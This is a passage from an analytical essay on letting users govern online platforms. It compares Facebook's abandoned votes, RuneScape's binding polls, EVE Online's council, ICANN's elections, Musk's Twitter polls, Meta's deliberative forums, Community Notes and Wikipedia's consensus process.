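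Better notice may have raised turnout in the last vote. Facebook emailed all of its users, and the number of votes nearly doubled, though part of the increase may have come from users who wanted to keep the right to vote. Some of the emails landed in spam folders. Even so, poor notice cannot explain most of the shortfall. If 30 percent of the people who knew about the vote had taken part, 668,872 votes would mean that only about 2.2 million people knew, or one user in 475. The true number was almost certainly much higher, given the email to a billion accounts and wide press coverage.

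Those who did vote had to accept or reject a whole package. On the December ballot, a user who liked the message filters but wanted to keep the votes could not say so. Gowder also objects that majorities may prefer one package to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. This could happen with three equal groups of users and three possible packages: the old terms, new terms that keep voting, and new terms that abolish it.

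| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old terms | New terms with voting | New terms without voting |
| B | New terms with voting | New terms without voting | Old terms |
| C | New terms without voting | Old terms | New terms with voting |

Groups A and C prefer the old terms to the new terms with voting. Groups A and B prefer the new terms with voting to the new terms without it. Groups B and C prefer the new terms without voting to the old terms. Each option loses to one of the others by two to one, so whoever chooses which two go on the ballot can choose the winner. Facebook had this power, as the Cambridge group had warned. It made no difference in 2012, when the company chose the options and still lost heavily twice, but it could decide a closer vote.

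Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, does not blame users for the failure of Facebook's voting scheme. In *Imagining a Roadmap to User-Led Governance of Meta* (2024), he calls it "dupe process", meaning that it looked fair but had almost no chance of changing anything. He notes that a recent runoff election in Chicago drew 35 percent of voters. Facebook required nearly the same turnout for a vote on its terms of service. Frazier also says that Zuckerberg created the scheme for publicity and knew it would never restrain the company. That is harder to establish, because Facebook gave a plausible reason for the quorum in 2009 and nobody had yet tried a vote on this scale. Facebook's decision to keep the quorum after a turnout of 0.3 percent is much harder to defend.

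### What users wrote during the last vote

In *A Democracy called Facebook?* (2018), Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos of the Technical University of Munich studied the comments that users left around the final vote. They collected 5,269 comments from Facebook's blog and its site governance page, all replying to four posts that announced the proposal, the start of voting, the end of voting and the result.

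Engelmann and colleagues used topic modeling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share. They built a table with a row for each comment and a column for each word. An algorithm then approximated this table as the product of two smaller ones, one linking comments to topics and the other linking topics to words. They had to set the number of topics in advance, so they tried different numbers and kept the one whose topics overlapped least, which was eleven. Five topics were in English, four in German, one in Spanish and one in a mixture of English and German.

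They sorted the topics into three themes. The first was poor notice. Users complained that their friends had never heard of the vote, or that Facebook's message had reached them a day late in a folder they never opened. The second was a demand to move the vote to our-policy.org, a website Schrems had set up. The third was opposition to Facebook's use of personal data, often expressed through a legal declaration copied from somebody else. Many people wrongly believed that Facebook owned everything they posted, and that a declaration in a comment would stop the company from using it.

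The study is good evidence of what commenters were upset about, but not of how common those complaints were among a billion users. People who never heard about the vote could hardly have commented on it in time. Engelmann and colleagues also removed all non-Latin characters, so their method could not pick up topics in languages such as Arabic, Russian or Hindi. The topics may also overstate the role of organized campaigns, because copied messages share nearly all their words and are easy for this kind of algorithm to find.

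Some of their criticisms of Facebook also need correcting. They write that the first vote had no comment period, but Facebook's press release set one of about 30 days, and users posted hundreds of comments. They also fault the company for not using its own best method of raising turnout. An experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US congressional elections had found that messages about voting could raise turnout, especially when users saw that their friends had voted. But Facebook did show stories about voters in 2009, and in June 2012 it let people tell their friends that they had voted. The criticism is therefore overstated, although Facebook could have done this automatically and more prominently.

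Their criticism of the process itself is stronger. To take part fully, a user had to read the proposal, comment on one page within a short period, and later return to vote through a separate app. Eleven proposals needed 7,000 comments each to reach a ballot, and only two got them. The researchers also say only Facebook explained to voters what the changes meant. They recommend that a company give users more time and let them help draft the rules as well as vote on them, and that outside groups publish competing explanations.

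### Facebook's case for ending the votes

Facebook's main argument, which Schrage made in November 2012, was that forcing a vote after 7,000 comments had rewarded "the quantity of comments over their quality". The evidence supports him. Many users had left one or two words of objection, and the Munich study found copied text in most of its topics. Polonetsky, who had praised the scheme when Facebook announced it, now called it a "noble experiment" that had not led to informed debate.

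But Facebook's own rule made a large number of comments the only way to get a vote. Schrems complained that the company demanded mass participation and then criticized him for organizing it. Ramasastry had warned in March 2009 that a simple count of comments might encourage fraud. LambdaMOO had counted signatures separately from the debate, so nobody had to fill the debate with objections to get a ballot. Facebook could have counted signatures this way instead of ending the votes.

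Schrage also argued that Facebook had outgrown the process. In 2009 it was a small private company with 200 million users. By 2012 it had sold shares to the public, agreed to regular privacy audits in a settlement with the FTC, and gone through the Irish audit. He said that regulators now held it accountable. This was partly true, since Schrems's complaints in Ireland had led to changes in Facebook's documents, which is more than any vote against the company achieved. Regulators can also limit what users may sensibly decide, because a binding vote might reject a change that the law requires. But Facebook's comment-and-vote clause, which Silicon Republic printed in full, already exempted changes made for "legal or administrative reasons".

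Facebook replaced the votes with email notices of changes, regular webcasts and a page where users could ask its chief privacy officer questions. It kept the seven-day comment period. These measures all gave users affective voice, a chance to be heard. According to Consumer Watchdog, Facebook told users who feared losing their influence that it only wanted to receive feedback in the most productive way possible.

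Facebook most likely never set up the user council it had promised in 2009, or let it lapse very early. The council might have been a natural replacement for voting, but Schrage did not mention it when he opened the two votes of 2012, when he proposed to end voting or when he announced the December result. When Frazier proposed an elected user council for Meta in 2024, he presented it as a new idea. The 2009 council would have been weak anyway, since Facebook planned to invite the first members itself. CBS News, in *Facebook Opens Up To User Debate And Vote*, had suggested at the time that users should choose them.

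Comments had some effect. Schrage (2012) acknowledged in *Responding to Your Feedback* that most comments on the November proposal were about the end of voting, but Facebook kept that part of the proposal. It did revise the clause on affiliates, adding that it would share data lawfully and ask for consent where the law required it. EPIC and another advocacy group, the Center for Digital Democracy, asked Zuckerberg to withdraw the whole proposal. He did not, and the new documents took effect on December 11, the day after voting closed.

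When Schrage announced the decision, he pointed out that less than one percent of users had voted. Ramasastry had warned in May 2009 that Facebook might one day use low turnout as a reason to stop holding votes. Schrems described the company's attitude more harshly: "democracy is only respected if it brings the right results".

Facebook overrode 589,141 votes in December 2012, although in February 2009 it had given way to more than 100,000 protesters, bad publicity and the threat of a federal complaint. The Cambridge group had argued before the first ballot that the company responded only to bad publicity that might drive users away. By 2012 Facebook had more than a billion users, and few of them could find all their friends anywhere else.

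## Holding polls the company obeys and electing user representatives

Jagex, the British company behind the online game RuneScape, has let players vote on changes to one of its games since 2013, and it drops proposals that lose. By 2022 fewer than 6 percent of active members voted, so a 30 percent quorum like Facebook's would have left the company free to ignore the results.

### Old School RuneScape's polls

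In 2013, Jagex launched Old School RuneScape, a revival of RuneScape as it was in 2007, alongside a two-week vote that drew 449,351 supporters. In a post titled *Old School RuneScape* announcing the result, chief executive Mark Gerhard promised that the company would make no design changes "without the community voting on it first".

Jagex publishes a blog post explaining what it wants to add, and players then vote inside the game, choosing yes, no or skip on each question. A voter must be a paying member with at least 25 hours of play and a total skill level of 300, according to Jagex's *Welcome to Old School RuneScape Polls*. These conditions make it slow and expensive to vote with fake accounts. A change needs 70 percent of the yes and no votes to pass, down from 75 percent until late 2022, and there is no minimum turnout.

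More people vote when more is at stake. The Old School RuneScape Wiki lists 20,257 votes in a July 2014 poll about the look of various items, and Jagex's *Old School Content Poll #73*, on a set of small improvements, drew 48,065 in September 2020. A 2019 poll on Warding, a proposed new skill, drew 125,147, the most of any content poll up to then.

| Date | Proposal | Votes in the poll | Yes | Result under the 75 percent rule |
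|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Redesign the Odium and Malediction wards | 20,257 | 74.4% | Failed by 128 votes |
| July 2014 | Redesign the Graceful outfit | 20,257 | 75.4% | Passed |
| July 2019 | Add the Warding skill | 125,147 | 66.4% | Failed |
| September 2020 | Let players move house by right-clicking the estate agent | 48,065 | 93% | Passed |

Warding is the best evidence that the polls bind the company. Jagex had proposed the skill, and 82,633 players voted for it and 41,726 against. Jagex said in *Warding Poll Results* (2019), posted the day voting closed, that it would not add the skill. Warding would also have failed at a 70 percent threshold, and it fell 819 votes short of the two-to-one majority that LambdaMOO required. The same year, Jagex cut short a poll on partnerships that would have brought new cosmetic rewards, because players' opposition was already clear.

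### What Jagex keeps off the ballot

By October 2022 Jagex thought the system was blocking too many updates. In *Polling Changes*, the company calculated that with fewer than 6 percent of members voting, 1.5 percent of members could stop an update. It lowered the threshold for passing to 70 percent, but this raised the share needed to block an update only to 1.8 percent. Most proposals were already passing with 80 percent or more, so the change helped only those that would have narrowly failed.

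Jagex's polls did little for players with minority tastes. Many more players prefer to fight monsters than each other, and those who like fighting other players suspected the larger group of "spite voting" against their rewards. Jagex discussed the complaint in *Polling PvP Updates* (2019). It tried letting only the affected players vote, and found that this helped some communities get their content but annoyed everyone else. It has since built tools for setting extra requirements on particular questions, which it expected to use mainly for opinion polls.

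Jagex also admitted that it often held polls too late. A full proposal needed so much detail that developers might be halfway through the work before anyone voted, and the company said this gave players "an illusion of choice". Under the new procedure, players first vote on a concept, such as whether to add a raid for groups of one to eight. If it passes, Jagex starts building and later polls the rewards and other important details. *Poll System Improvements*, a later update, labels each poll to tell voters what it does. In a "lock-in" poll, Jagex promises to make whatever passes 70 percent, while an "opinion" poll is only advisory.

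Jagex's biggest change in 2022 was to list subjects it would no longer poll. Its *Polling Charter* (2022) exempts membership prices, bug fixes, graphics, temporary events, tutorials for new players, and changes for accessibility or diversity. It also exempts "integrity" changes, which Jagex makes to keep the game fair even when most voters would object. The company gave the example of weakening a dragon spear attack that had become too powerful when players stacked its effects.

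Some of these exemptions are easy to defend. New players can't vote on their own tutorial, and a majority that profits from a bug has a reason to keep it. The exemption for graphics is harder to justify, since players had voted on them for years. Together, the exemptions are a large retreat from Gerhard's promise that players would vote on every design change. But Jagex had already been making changes without polls, and by its own account had done so inconsistently. Players could now at least check a decision against a written list. The *Polling charter* was still on the game's website in June 2026.

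### Why Jagex kept obeying

Facebook asked its users to compare two contracts, while Old School RuneScape players might vote on whether a right-click should let them move their in-game house. Anyone who has played for 25 hours can judge that in seconds. Players also vote on each item on the ballot separately, and they will notice the change when it arrives.

Jagex also has more reason to listen. Members pay for the game and can stop paying, and many joined Old School because they wanted a version that would not change without their consent, so ignoring a vote would damage the product itself. Customers can also make a company listen without a vote. In October 2026, Jagex canceled RuneScape Reignited, a fresh-start project for the main game, less than two weeks after announcing it because players criticized it (Gamereactor, *Player Criticism Brings RuneScape Reignited to an End*, 2026).

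Jagex also loses fairly little by obeying a "no", since the game stays as it was and only some design work is wasted. It doesn't poll players on prices, where a "no" could cost it much more. Old School's record therefore shows that a company will follow votes on questions it has chosen to ask, but it is weaker evidence that a company would follow votes that threaten its income.

Jagex did let players vote on a source of income in 2025, in the main RuneScape game. *Vote On The Future of Treasure Hunter, MTX & RuneScape* offered to remove Treasure Hunter, a feature that used paid keys, if at least 100,000 people voted yes within two weeks. This was still the company's own proposal, and players who disliked it could only abstain.

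### EVE Online's elected council

Players of EVE Online, a space game made by the Icelandic company CCP, elect a Council of Stellar Management to advise the company. The council began in 2008 by collecting players' complaints and passing them on to CCP. By 2011 CCP was also testing ideas on the council and using its advice to decide what to work on first, according to Engadget's *EVE Online's sixth CSM election results are in* (2011). CCP flew the members elected in 2010 to Iceland for a four-day summit. Hearing ideas early gives members a chance to influence plans before CCP commits to them. But voters have trouble judging this work, because other players do not see most of the ideas that CCP drops or changes.

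The council cannot block anything. In *Introducing Your CSM21 Representatives*, wilhelm2451 (2026) wrote that the company had long ignored members from "null sec", the lawless regions where large player alliances hold territory, and that it "does what it feels like". He belongs to one of those alliances, Goonswarm Federation, so he is not neutral, but he is right that the company doesn't have to take the council's advice.

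CCP uses the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates. Anyone who reaches a quota wins a seat, and votes beyond the quota pass to those voters' next choices. If nobody reaches the quota, the last-placed candidate drops out and their votes pass on in the same way. Imperium News' *CSM 17 Results Announced* reported a quota of 2,661 out of 30,814 votes in 2022. In the October and November 2026 election, three candidates won in the first round, while the last three seats took 43 rounds to fill. Ten members win seats this way, and the company adds two from those who finished 11th to 20th. CCP says it does this to fill gaps in expertise, but wilhelm2451 suspects that CCP can also pick people who already agree with it.

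Turnout has risen and fallen with no clear trend. Engadget's *EVE Online's fifth CSM election results are in* (2010) put it at 12.67 percent of eligible accounts in 2010, up from 7.36 percent in the previous election, and noted that new players were much less likely to vote than veterans. The record is 59,109 votes in 2012, according to nosygamer (2021). CCP's *Here's Your CSM 20!* (2025) announced that the 2025 election came second with 49,870 votes, and every account that voted could claim an in-game reward. In 2026 the total fell by about a third, to 32,675. These figures count accounts, and one person can own several.

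Low turnout helps organized groups. In 2026 Goonswarm got 6,470 accounts, a fifth of all voters, to submit the same ranked ballot, and it won three of the ten elected seats. Null-sec alliances took six of the twelve places in all. Ranked voting still left room for others, since two of the last three elected seats went to candidates from the safer regions where many newcomers play. An alliance with 6,470 votes could have won far more seats if each voter could back ten candidates and the top ten won.

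### ICANN's one worldwide election

EVE's council has lasted 18 years with no formal power. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, gave users real power in 2000 and took it away within two years.

ICANN let internet users elect five of the 19 directors on its board, one for each region of the world. Anyone with an email address and a verifiable postal address could register for free. ICANN then mailed each applicant a code to enter online to activate their membership. It had expected 5,000 to 10,000 members, but more than 158,000 people registered. Of these, 76,183 activated their membership, according to ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000), and 34,035 voted in October. That was about 45 percent of activated members and 22 percent of those who registered.

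Voters ranked up to seven candidates in their region. Until somebody had a majority, the candidate with the fewest votes dropped out and those votes went to the voters' next choices. ICANN (2000) reported 17,745 votes in the Asia and Pacific region and 130 in Africa. Each region had one seat, so a vote in Africa carried about 136 times as much weight as one in Asia and the Pacific. The planners had accepted this imbalance to keep the board geographically diverse, and expected later elections for other seats to offset it.

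The winners included critics of ICANN. InternetNews' *ICANN Names Names* described Karl Auerbach, elected in North America, as a reformer who had accused ICANN of colluding with special interests. Europe elected Andy Mueller-Maguhn, a member of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club.

### Capture, cost and the end of the vote

The main complaint about the election was that a government, company or campaign could capture a seat by signing up enough supporters. The Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* described heavy promotion in Japan, China, Korea and Taiwan, some of it apparently backed by states. It also cited later information that a Japanese company and government agencies had sought votes for a Japanese candidate. In Europe, press coverage and activists had produced a large German turnout. The report's author, who had helped design the election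 and knew of these campaigns only secondhand, judged the registration process "seriously flawed" but still valid.

Checking identities was also expensive. ICANN had planned its staff, budget and computers for about 20,000 registrants, so a late rush overwhelmed its server and an unknown number of people could not sign up. Some letters with codes never arrived, especially in countries with poor postal services. ICANN's At-Large Study Committee concluded in its *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001) that elections based on email addresses were open to capture, and that adding postal checks could ruin ICANN's finances.

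The committee still wanted elections, though, and proposed that domain name owners pay a fee to elect six of the 19 directors. This would have helped with the cost of elections and with verifying voters' identities, but it would have excluded most internet users. The committee also admitted that somebody could still capture a region's election.

The board rejected elections altogether on March 14, 2002. ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes 14 March 2002* (2002) record its worry about "an easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters". Fourteen directors voted for the resolution, including three of the five whom users had elected. Two abstained, and only Auerbach voted against. One of those three, Ivan Moura Campos, argued that voting without real participation was at best a smoke screen.

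The study committee had wanted a supermajority rule to protect users' seats from the rest of the board. That rule would probably not have saved the elections, since 82 percent of the directors present supported the resolution. Requiring a majority of the elected directors to agree would not have stopped it either, if they had voted the same way. Only a rule that sent the question back to the voters might have stopped it.

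In June 2002 ICANN's board adopted a reform plan that gave users an advisory committee with no vote. One critic, Jamie Love, complained in InternetNews' *Directors Approve Lynn Reform* that users would become "a volunteer focus group" for the staff. ICANN has not held another worldwide election of directors by individual users.

### Elon Musk's polls at will

Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022, used the site's ordinary polling feature to let users vote on company decisions. In November he asked whether to restore Donald Trump's account, which Twitter had suspended after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. PhoneArena's *Twitter users asked to decide whether Musk should step down as head* reports that 51.8 percent voted to restore the account, and Musk did so.

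On December 18, after an outcry over a new ban on links to rival platforms, Musk promised a vote on all major policy changes. He then asked users whether he should step down as head of Twitter and said he would abide by the result. Fortune (2022) reported that the poll was open for 12 hours and that 57.5 percent said yes. The final count was 17,502,391 votes, according to The Week's *Elon Musk's Twitter poll says he should step down as CEO*. That is about 26 times as many as in Facebook's largest vote.

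Nobody could say how many people those votes represented, since Twitter did not check that each account belonged to a different person. When one user suggested that bots had swung the result, Musk replied "Interesting", though Fortune (2022) noted that the user had offered no evidence. Another user proposed that only paying subscribers should vote on policy. The Week's *Twitter users vote for Elon Musk to quit platform* quotes Musk's answer, "Good point. Twitter will make that change". Some users compared this to a poll tax. Old School RuneScape also limits voting to paying members, but it publishes that condition in advance, whereas Musk agreed to his after losing the poll.

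Musk remained chief executive until Linda Yaccarino took over in June 2023, and he kept control of the company after that. He had set no deadline for leaving, so it is hard to say whether he broke his promise or was slow to keep it.

Musk chose the poll's question, timing and length, and no one could have made him hold it. Users have a standing right to vote when rules published in advance specify which decisions need a ballot, who can vote, what majority wins and what the operator must then do. Musk's promise of votes on "major policy changes" came closest to this, but he did not define "major" or say who would decide which changes qualified.

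Old School's players have part of such a right. Jagex has committed itself to polling new content, but players cannot call a poll themselves, as Facebook's users could with 7,000 comments. They also do not control the polling rules. When Jagex asked players about the system in 2017, 56.3 percent thought the company polled about the right amount, 29.1 percent wanted more changes made without a poll, and 14.6 percent wanted fewer, according to Jagex's *Old School Polls*. In 2022 the company announced that it was lowering the threshold and would no longer poll some subjects at all. Its charter exempts future changes to the polling system from polls.

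## Asking a sample of users, or letting users rate

Musk's poll drew more than 17 million votes, but it didn't show whether most Twitter users wanted him to step down, because the voters had chosen to take part. A company can avoid this problem by picking users at random and giving them time to study a question before they answer. It can also let users rate individual items, such as notes correcting false posts, instead of asking them about policy. Meta has tried both methods.

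### Why a thousand people can be enough

Suppose a company draws 1,000 users at random and asks whether they support a rule. At 95 percent confidence, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share in favor and n is the size of the sample. If half are in favor, this comes to 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. If the company repeated the draw many times, about 95 percent of the samples would fall within 3 points of the true figure.

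The formula does not include the service's total number of users. A correction for population size exists, but it matters only when the sample is a large share of all users. With 10,000 users, it would cut the margin from 3.1 points to 2.9, and with a billion, it would make no visible difference. Halving the margin takes a sample four times as large.

The margin-of-error formula assumes that every user was equally likely to vote, so it is unreliable when voters select themselves. In Facebook's last vote, 88 percent of 668,872 voters opposed the company's proposal, and the formula would give a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point. But the result would have been the same if users had been evenly split and opponents had been 7.4 times as likely to vote as supporters. Turnout was so low that this would have required votes from only 0.11 percent of opponents and 0.015 percent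 of supporters.

People can refuse to join a random sample too. Suppose users are evenly split on a rule, but 12 percent of its supporters accept the invitation and only 8 percent of its opponents do. The sample will show 60 percent support, ten points too high, and a larger sample will not fix this. Pollsters adjust by giving more weight to groups that responded less, but Rethink Priorities cautions in *Methodology* that such bias is difficult or impossible to correct without a benchmark, such as a census. A platform has part of a benchmark, since it usually knows the country and activity of the users who refused, but it does not know their opinions.

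Even in a perfect sample, users can only answer the question they are asked, and the sponsor usually writes that question. On a service with a billion users, a sample of 1,000 also includes only one user in a million, and if the rest never hear about it, the company can easily ignore the result.

### Meta's Community Forums

An ordinary poll records what people think before they have looked into a subject. In the 1990s James Fishkin, now at Stanford, introduced Deliberative Polling to find out what they would think afterward. Participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss proposals in small groups and question experts. They then take the survey again, without having to reach a consensus.

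Meta began in 2022 with a pilot on climate misinformation that involved 257 people in five countries. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that worked with Meta, found that some participants had trouble telling false claims from content that was misleading but not false. That December, more than 6,300 people in 32 countries spent a weekend discussing bullying and harassment in virtual reality. The main question was how far a company should police "members-only" spaces, which people choose to join and may expect to be private.

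They met by video on a platform built at Stanford, where moderating software manages the queue of speakers, limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts people who have been quiet and steps in when someone is uncivil. The agenda had 56 proposals, each with arguments for and against, and an outside committee vetted the briefing materials. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll* gives the share of participants who supported each proposal before and after the discussions. These are the main proposals on members-only spaces. All except the video proposal apply only where bullying has happened repeatedly.

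| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Notify users when they enter the space | 76% | 85% |
| Make creators take a course on moderating | 67% | 78% |
| Give platform owners access to video capture | 59% | 71% |
| Take action against creators | 57% | 67% |
| Make the space less visible | 53% | 63% |
| Stop creators from making money from it | 49% | 54% |
| Stop creators from inviting more people | 43% | 49% |
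| Ban creators from making more such spaces | 38% | 45% |
| Remove the space | 39% | 43% |

Support rose for every measure in the table, but most participants still rejected the three harshest. Participants' scores on nine factual questions also rose by about ten percentage points.

People may change their answers because someone asks them twice, so a control group of similar size took both surveys without reading the materials or joining a discussion. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) compared this group with the people who deliberated. For each question, they checked every pair of participants in a group to see whether the one who was more supportive at first was still more supportive at the end. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that switched. The median was 0.248 among people who deliberated and 0.296 in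 the control group, which means that about 62 and 65 percent of pairs, respectively, kept their order. The difference is small but appeared on 69 of 71 questions.

Disagreement grew among deliberators on 28 of the 71 questions, but on only two in the control group. The control group neither deliberated nor received briefing materials, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of discussion from the effect of reading.

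A person's discussion group may also affect their answers. Goyal and colleagues studied transcripts from a separate 2021 event with 617 participants at US colleges and other post-secondary institutions. In groups whose members spoke more favorably about a proposal, average opinion moved further toward it, even among those who didn't speak about it. This is a correlation, and people may have spoken favorably because the briefing had already persuaded them. But if group members do influence each other, their final answers are not independent, and the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

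In October 2023, Meta held a forum on generative AI with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. This forum also had a control group, and Goyal and colleagues found more reordering among deliberators than in the control group on 41 of 44 questions. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use people's past conversations, as long as users know about it. In October 2024, Meta held another forum with 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They favored humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

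The 2024 forum shows how a sponsor can frame a result. Meta chose the subject, and one of the two questions was how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users", which presupposes that they should. Participants could still oppose particular proposals, as they had in 2022.

### What Meta did with the answers

Meta announced in advance that the recommendations would be "non-binding". In *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022), it promised only to publish the results with a response and an explanation of any action it would take.

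Meta's example from the 2022 forum is mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public worlds on Horizon, its virtual reality service, but the forum's central question concerned members-only spaces. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta credits the participants with guiding its notices about AI activity and its approach to chatbot memory, and with helping a design team choose a more neutral default for AI agents. These are real product decisions, but the only account of how they came about is Meta's, and a company selling personalized assistants might have made most of them anyway. A plan that Meta dropped because a forum opposed it would be better evidence of the forums' influence.

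In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents in a forum that Meta shared with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks, though less so if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. With about 250 people per country, the margin of error for each country would be around 6 percentage points at best. Meta held its own forum on AI wearables, such as glasses, that month, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the results in June. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has announced a second industry-wide forum for later in 2026, with more companies.

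### Ovadya's case for a mandate

Aviv Ovadya, a technologist who was then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, wanted companies to promise more than a response. The Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy*, his 2021 paper, proposes "platform assemblies", modeled on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland used on abortion and France on climate policy. His example is an assembly on political advertising on Facebook in the United States:

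1. Facebook pays an independent organization a fixed sum to run an assembly on a set question.
2. It commits in advance to adopt any recommendation that wins more than, say, 70 percent of the assembly's vote. It can also, or instead, promise a detailed explanation whenever it rejects one with more than 50 percent.
3. The organizer invites politicians, advocacy groups, experts and Facebook's own staff to argue for the policies they prefer.
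4. Every user in the country may join a pool, and a lottery picks about 100 of them to match the population.
5. The members, who are paid, spend one to three weekends learning about the subject and at least one more deliberating. The public can watch the hearings, but the small-group discussions are private.
6. The assembly votes on each proposal, and Facebook keeps its commitment.

Ovadya argues that executives and governments are poor judges of such questions because each has a stake in the answer. Executives often do not want the responsibility either. Ordinary users have little to gain personally, so their decision would carry a "people's mandate" that the company could cite when politicians pressured it. He writes that an expert board can be independent but is still an elite body.

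If 70 percent of a sample of 100 vote in favor, the margin of error is about 9 points, so between 61 and 79 percent of all users would probably agree if they had gone through the same process. The high threshold is therefore a sensible guard against an unlucky draw. The pool is a weaker part of the design because users volunteer for it. The lottery can match the population on age or region, but it cannot include people who never signed up.

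If Meta had applied Ovadya's thresholds to its 2022 forum, it would have had to adopt three of the nine measures in the table: the notices, the course for creators and access to video. It would have had to explain rejecting any of the next three. Two of the three binding measures had less than 70 percent support before the discussions, so deliberation would have changed what Meta had to do.

In June 2022, Ovadya told Platformer that several major platforms were evaluating the idea (*To build trust, platforms should try a little democracy*). Meta's forums used a representative sample but left out the advance commitment, so they could not test whether a company would obey an assembly whose decision it disliked. Ovadya's plan lets the company choose the question, though he suggests that a body like the Oversight Board could choose it instead. The political theorist Hélène Landemore would not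 let AI companies choose it at all. Her *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both the companies and national governments.

### How Community Notes works

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end fact-checking by outside organizations in the United States and introduce Community Notes, a system that X had run since 2021. This was one of Meta's largest recent policy changes, but the company did not put it to a forum. It also did not consult the Oversight Board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*.

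In Community Notes, volunteers called contributors write short notes adding context to other people's posts. On Meta's platforms, a contributor must be over 18, have an account more than six months old with no severe violations, and verify a phone number or use two-factor authentication. Meta admits applicants from a waiting list gradually and at random, which makes it harder for a group to join together. Every note must link to a supporting source. Other contributors rate each note "helpful" or "not helpful" and choose a reason from a list.

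Community Notes shows a note on a post only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. Suppose 800 contributors belong to one camp and 200 to another. Ninety percent of the larger camp and 10 percent of the smaller rate a partisan note helpful, while 65 percent of each camp rate a more neutral note helpful. The partisan note would win a simple count, with 740 helpful ratings to 650, but Community Notes favors the neutral one.

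X's published algorithm does this by estimating each rating as a sum:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for support that comes from a shared viewpoint, so a note needs a high enough score on helpfulness alone. The algorithm infers contributors' viewpoints from their past ratings, without labels such as liberal or conservative, so it could divide them by their favorite soccer star if that explained the ratings best. Meta built its version from X's code.

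### Few notes, and late ones

Most proposed Community Notes never appear. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* collects research on X's system, including a study of notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025. In that study, 8.3 percent reached "helpful" status, after an average delay of 26 hours, and 87.7 percent still needed more ratings. Another analysis found that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post. Meta reported in September 2025 that it had published about 6 percent of its notes.

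A high threshold is partly deliberate, since it keeps out weak and partisan notes, but it also keeps out good ones. One study found that among misleading posts on X for which contributors had proposed accurate notes, 74 percent never had those notes shown to users. During the 2024 riots that followed the Southport stabbings in Britain, five accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts, only one of which received a note.

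Some studies found that a note can substantially reduce a post's reach once users see the note. Others concluded that notes arrive too late to do much in the early hours, when a false post spreads fastest. These findings are compatible, because a note can work well on later readers even if most people saw the post before the note appeared.

The agreement rule does not stop all manipulation. Recent research on X found that if 5 to 20 percent of raters were bad, they could suppress helpful notes they targeted. On Meta's platforms, ratings can still remove a note during the two weeks after it appears. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had not detected any coordinated gaming.

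### The Oversight Board's warning

Meta asked the Board which countries to leave out if it expanded Community Notes beyond the United States. On March 26, 2026, the Board warned that expansion could pose "significant human rights risks" in some places. It advised Meta to stay out of countries in crisis or prolonged conflict and, at first, also out of those with a history of large disinformation networks or persistent obstacles to internet access. It also advised Meta to wait to enter repressive countries until it can show that it protects contributors' identities.

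The Board also questioned whether the algorithm would work in societies with several overlapping divisions. X's version measures disagreement along a single dimension. In a country divided by religion, language and caste, two large groups that disagree about most things might share a prejudice against a minority. The algorithm would treat their agreement as the consensus it rewards, and could publish a note attacking that minority. Experts told the Board that an algorithm could take account of several divisions at once.

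The Board wanted to see, every six months during the early expansion, Meta's criteria for choosing countries. Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated on June 5, 2026, describes the company's response as "implementing in part". Meta promised to keep the Board informed but did not accept the six-month schedule.

Contributors have more direct power over individual notes than forum participants have over policy. When enough of them agree, the note goes up without a manager's approval, provided it does not break Meta's content rules. But X and Meta decide who may contribute, how much agreement a note needs and what happens to the post. On Meta's platforms, a note does not reduce the post's distribution the way a fact-checker's rating could. X publishes its code, so contributors can inspect how it selects notes. If they think the system hides too many accurate notes, they can rate more notes, complain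 or leave, but they cannot vote to change the rule.

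## Deciding by discussion, as Wikipedia does

Contributors to English Wikipedia, unlike contributors to Community Notes, can change the rules they work under, and they do so by discussion. One contributor proposes a change, others argue about it in public, and an experienced volunteer reads the arguments and writes down what the group has decided. No minimum number of people has to take part, and the volunteer may rule against the side with more votes. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the servers, usually doesn't intervene.

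### From talk page to rule

Wikipedia editors call the outcome consensus, meaning the result that the arguments best support under existing policy, even if not everyone agrees. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, the result need not satisfy everyone completely, and it is often better to accept an imperfect compromise and improve it later.

A change to a site-wide rule typically goes through these steps:

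1. An editor raises the idea on a talk page, the discussion page attached to every article and policy, or at the "village pump", a central forum.
2. If the matter is important or editors cannot agree, someone opens a request for comment, or RfC. This is a short, neutral question that the software advertises to editors across the site, usually for 30 days. Most people who respond write "support" or "oppose" and give a reason.
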